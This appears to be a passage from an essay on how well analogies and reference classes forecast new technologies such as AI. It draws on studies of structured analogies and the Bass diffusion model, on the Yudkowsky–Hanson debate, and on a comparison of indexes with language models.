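Whether an argument from analogy is sound is a separate question from how well analogies have worked in forecasting. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested the forecasting by asking experts to predict the decisions people would make in eight conflicts. In their method, each expert lists similar past cases, rates how similar each one is, and matches its outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the new conflict. An administrator then derives the forecast from these answers, so the expert can't adjust it at the end.

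Experts who used only their own judgment were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. Forecasts made with structured analogies were right 46% of the time. The figure rose to 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Those experts may have known more about conflicts, so we can't attribute all of their accuracy to the method. Working together did not make the experts' forecasts more accurate.

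Unaided experts forecast poorly even when they felt confident. INFORMS, a professional association for operations research, describes a related study in *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*. Experts were right in 28% of the 68 forecasts they felt sure about and 41% of the 35 they felt unsure about. The gap may be due to chance with so few forecasts, but the experts were clearly not more accurate when they felt sure.

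Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, also report a benefit. Structured analogies improved the accuracy of forecasts about the impact of events such as conflicts and epidemics by an average of 8.4% over unaided judgment.

These results may not carry over to AI, for several reasons. A forecaster of a conflict chooses among a few possible decisions, whereas a forecaster of AI may have to give a date or an amount. There have been many strikes, takeovers and border disputes, but very few technologies comparable to AI. The best results also came from people with direct experience of a similar case, and nobody alive today managed a factory while it was being electrified.

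### Forecasting new products from old ones

Consumer products are more like AI than conflicts are, though still very different from it. *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales* (Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran, 2013) used 23 electronic products launched in the United States before 1995, such as fax machines and camcorders, to forecast the sales of 21 later ones, such as digital cameras and smartphones.

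They relied on the Bass model, which divides the reasons for buying something new into two. Some people buy without regard to what others do, and some buy because others already have. In words,

new buyers in a year = (*p* + *q* × share who have already bought) × number who haven't

where *p* measures independent buying and *q* measures imitation. Suppose a market has 1,000 potential buyers, *p* is 0.02 and *q* is 0.4. In the first year 20 people buy. By the time half the market has bought, the model gives (0.02 + 0.4 × 0.5) × 500 = 110 new buyers a year. A product that hasn't gone on sale yet has no record from which to estimate *p* and *q*, so forecasters borrow them from older products.

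Goodwin and his co-authors scored the similarity of old and new products on features such as portability, purpose and the number of days' work needed to afford one. They then compared several ways of choosing which old products to borrow from:

| Source of *p* and *q* | Average error, as a share of the product's average yearly sales |
|---|---|
| One old product, picked at random | 69% |
| The most similar old product | 65% |
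| The five most similar | 53% |
| All 23 | 53% |
| The best single product, picked with hindsight | 30% |

The difference between the random product and the most similar one was not statistically significant. Many of the new products did have a good match, but the researchers didn't find it using their idea of similarity. Averaging several cases helped more than looking for the perfect one, though adding more than five or six brought little benefit. Real forecasts would probably have been worse, because the researchers used later sales to estimate the size of each market.

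The later products also had higher values of *q* than the earlier ones. Goodwin and colleagues suggest that the internet may have strengthened word of mouth, and other researchers point to rapidly falling prices. Whatever the cause, forecasters who relied on the older products tended to expect too little imitation, and averaging values from more of those products couldn't have corrected this. Forecasts of AI based on steam and electric motors could have the same fault.

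### When the list of cases decides the answer

Green and Armstrong also applied their method to fears about global warming by collecting 26 earlier alarms about harm from human activity. The statistician Andrew Gelman liked the general approach but not how they carried it out. In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, Gelman (2013) examined power lines and radon (a radioactive gas that can collect in houses), the two cases he knew something about.

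They scored each earlier forecast as accurate, as wrong because the effect was minor or absent, or as wrong in direction. They put radon in the last group, which would mean that radon in the home saves lives, although most experts believe it causes thousands of cancers a year in the United States. A reader of Gelman's post noticed that they had scored none of the 26 forecasts as accurate, so a mechanical rule based on that list could only predict another false alarm.

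The same thing could easily happen with AI. If a researcher asks experts for past technologies that people overestimated, the answers will suggest that people overestimate AI. Asking for technologies that took the world by surprise would produce answers that suggest the opposite.

### Three classes, three forecasts

A reference class is the set of past cases whose record a forecaster uses to predict a new one. The difficulty is that everything belongs to many classes at once. A 60-year-old marathon runner who smokes belongs to the classes of smokers, marathon runners and people of 60, and each gives a different life expectancy. AI has the same problem:

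| If AI is a … | Past cases | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Software product | Thousands, including spreadsheets and web browsers | People take it up within a few years, and a successor soon replaces it |
| General-purpose technology | Steam, electricity, computing and perhaps a few others | Large gains in productivity come 25 to 81 years after a late starting point, which from GPT-3 means between 2045 and 2101 |
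| New kind of intelligent agent | Humans, and arguably nothing else | It eventually changes the world more than any tool has, but the date is anybody's guess |

All three descriptions are reasonable. Some of the conflict disappears if people are asking different questions, since the record of software may help predict next year's users but be little help in predicting who will be in charge in 2050. But anyone who wants to know how much AI will add to output by 2035 still has to choose one of the three. Software has the most past cases, while the class of intelligent agents has only one but shares the feature of AI that worries people most.

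Putting a technology in a familiar category may not help to forecast it. Goodwin and colleagues examined published figures for 54 products in five groups, from farm equipment to consumer electronics. After they adjusted for launch date, market size and length of record, *p* and *q* did not differ significantly between the groups. Knowing that a product was medical equipment, for example, was little help in predicting how quickly it would spread. Similarly, calling AI a general-purpose technology helps with a forecast only if something that makes a technology general-purpose also determines how quickly its effects appear.

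### Surface likeness and causal stories

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued since 2008 against forecasting AI by grouping it with things it resembles, because things that look alike may work differently, and what they will do depends on how they work. In *Failure By Analogy* he mocked the hope that neural networks would be intelligent because, like brains, they do many things in parallel, and asked why nobody compared them to an earthworm's brain instead.

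The example is less convincing now that neural networks have produced the most capable AI there is. The original argument still wasn't a good one, because resemblance to a brain couldn't show which networks would work, and many designs that resembled brains never did.

Yudkowsky accepts that, for repeated tasks, past records predict outcomes better than people's plans do. Someone's Christmas shopping this year is about as similar to last year's as last year's was to the one before, so the old finishing dates are a good guide. AI differs from electricity far more than one Christmas differs from another. He also borrows the economist Robert Lucas's warning that a historical pattern can fail when the behaviour behind it changes. For years, inflation and unemployment seemed to move in opposite directions, but this relationship broke down in the 1970s, when policy had come to rely on it and people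 had learned to expect inflation. AI may similarly change how firms and researchers behave.

Detailed causal stories, however, have a poor record of their own. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman worked with a team writing a school textbook in Israel. Judging by their progress, the members expected to finish in about two years. Kahneman then asked an expert on the team how long similar groups had taken. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished, and he could think of none that had taken less than seven years. The book took eight years. The expert had known the other groups' record but hadn't used it in his own estimate.

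A story also becomes less probable with each step it needs, though the extra detail often makes it more convincing. If a forecast has five steps and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all five happen is

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, preferred concepts that people had already tested on many familiar cases. He thought a new theory of how minds improve themselves might be correct, but there was no record to judge it by.

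Each side needs the other's method, because we have to reason about causes to decide which past cases are relevant, and without past cases we have little to check that reasoning against. For the electricity argument, this means looking for other technologies whose users had to reorganise, whether or not economists call them general-purpose. That class would have more than three members, including container shipping, which needed new ports, and computerised hospital records.

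### An index points and a model composes

The comparison of AI with print has a different weakness, because people who use it often leave unclear which feature of print they mean. It could be the number of copies, the challenge to old authorities or the speed of change. Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, offer a method for making such comparisons precise. The three researchers, who work at Google, ask three things about each technology:

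- The site, which is the human activity where people use it. The telegraph sped up reports at the site of news, and helped to create modern speculation at the site of commodity markets.
- The organising principle, or what the technology does with its material there.
- The mechanism that puts the principle into practice.

They then distinguish between structural consequences, which the mechanism makes unavoidable, and contingent ones, which depend on people's choices and institutions. By their account, print made identical copies possible wherever people used it, but the split in the Catholic Church also depended on translations into everyday languages and princes willing to protect the reformers.

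Their main example compares an index with a language model. Both are useful when somebody is trying to find something out.

| | Index | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Organising principle | Point to where the information is | Produce a probable answer |
| Mechanism | A page number, a catalogue card or a web link | Prediction from patterns across the training text |
| What the user gets | A source to read and judge | A finished answer |

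Suppose a patient wants to know whether two medicines are safe to take together. An index might lead the patient to a regulator's leaflet and a stranger's forum post, which are easy to tell apart. A language model blends both kinds of material during training, so claims from either may appear in the same confident prose. A patient who asks the model also won't see the neighbouring entry in the leaflet, which might have mentioned alcohol.

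Qadri and colleagues call this loss of sources structural, because the model breaks text into fragments and learns patterns across all of it before anyone asks a question. Many products now search for documents first and give them to the model along with the question. Qadri and colleagues think this only partly restores the link to sources, because the user still reads the model's rewording rather than the document. Adding citations afterwards doesn't change this mechanism.

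They concede that the line between structural and contingent is open to dispute. A model's answer may be impossible to trace because of how training works, or because companies have chosen not to publish their training data or invest enough in understanding what happens inside their models. The loss of sources may not be structural either. One remedy they suggest is to use a model only to search and summarise a fixed collection that people can inspect. If that works, the loss comes from using a model alone, not from every system that contains one, so product designers have more control over it than the word "structural" suggests.

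Although the line between structural and contingent consequences is blurred, the distinction helps show what a historical case can support. A structural consequence should recur wherever the same mechanism does, while a contingent one should recur only if the surrounding conditions are also similar. The ability to power each machine separately was a structural consequence of electric motors. The forty-year wait was contingent, so a forecaster who expects a similar wait for AI has to show that AI faces comparable conditions.

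### Faults that recur

Some mistakes occur in every kind of comparison, and the most common is relying on too few cases. The delays shrank from steam to electricity to computing, but this could be chance rather than a trend. Three different numbers can be arranged in six orders, so even in random order they would fall steadily one time in six.

Forecasters also remember successes and forget failures. SAS's *Forecasting new products (Part 3)* (2014), from a company that sells forecasting software, observes that people don't like to predict that their own product will flop, so they ignore similar products that did. Lists of general-purpose technologies also leave out failures, because they include only technologies that have already spread. In the 1950s some engineers expected nuclear power to drive aircraft as well as power stations, and the United States spent about a billion dollars on nuclear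 aircraft before cancelling the program in 1961. To estimate how often promising technologies become general-purpose, a forecaster has to count cases like this too.

Simplified history is harder to spot, because the simple version is usually the famous one. Soviet spies got round the Manhattan Project's security, according to a study by the philosopher Toby Ord that Hatz describes, but people who want a Manhattan Project for AI often picture a programme that kept its secrets. Ord rejects proposals to leave AI safety work until just before powerful AI arrives. He expects key ideas to leak at a similar rate even under wartime security, which would keep rivals close behind and leave little time for safety research.

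A forecaster who dates a technology's start too late will underestimate how long it took to spread. Goodwin and colleagues excluded turntables because their sales figures began only in 1980, decades after people started buying them. Anyone who treated 1980 as the launch would have concluded that a new product reaches its peak much sooner than it does. Similarly, AI seems to have spread almost at once if we count from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, but researchers built the first neural networks in the 1950s.
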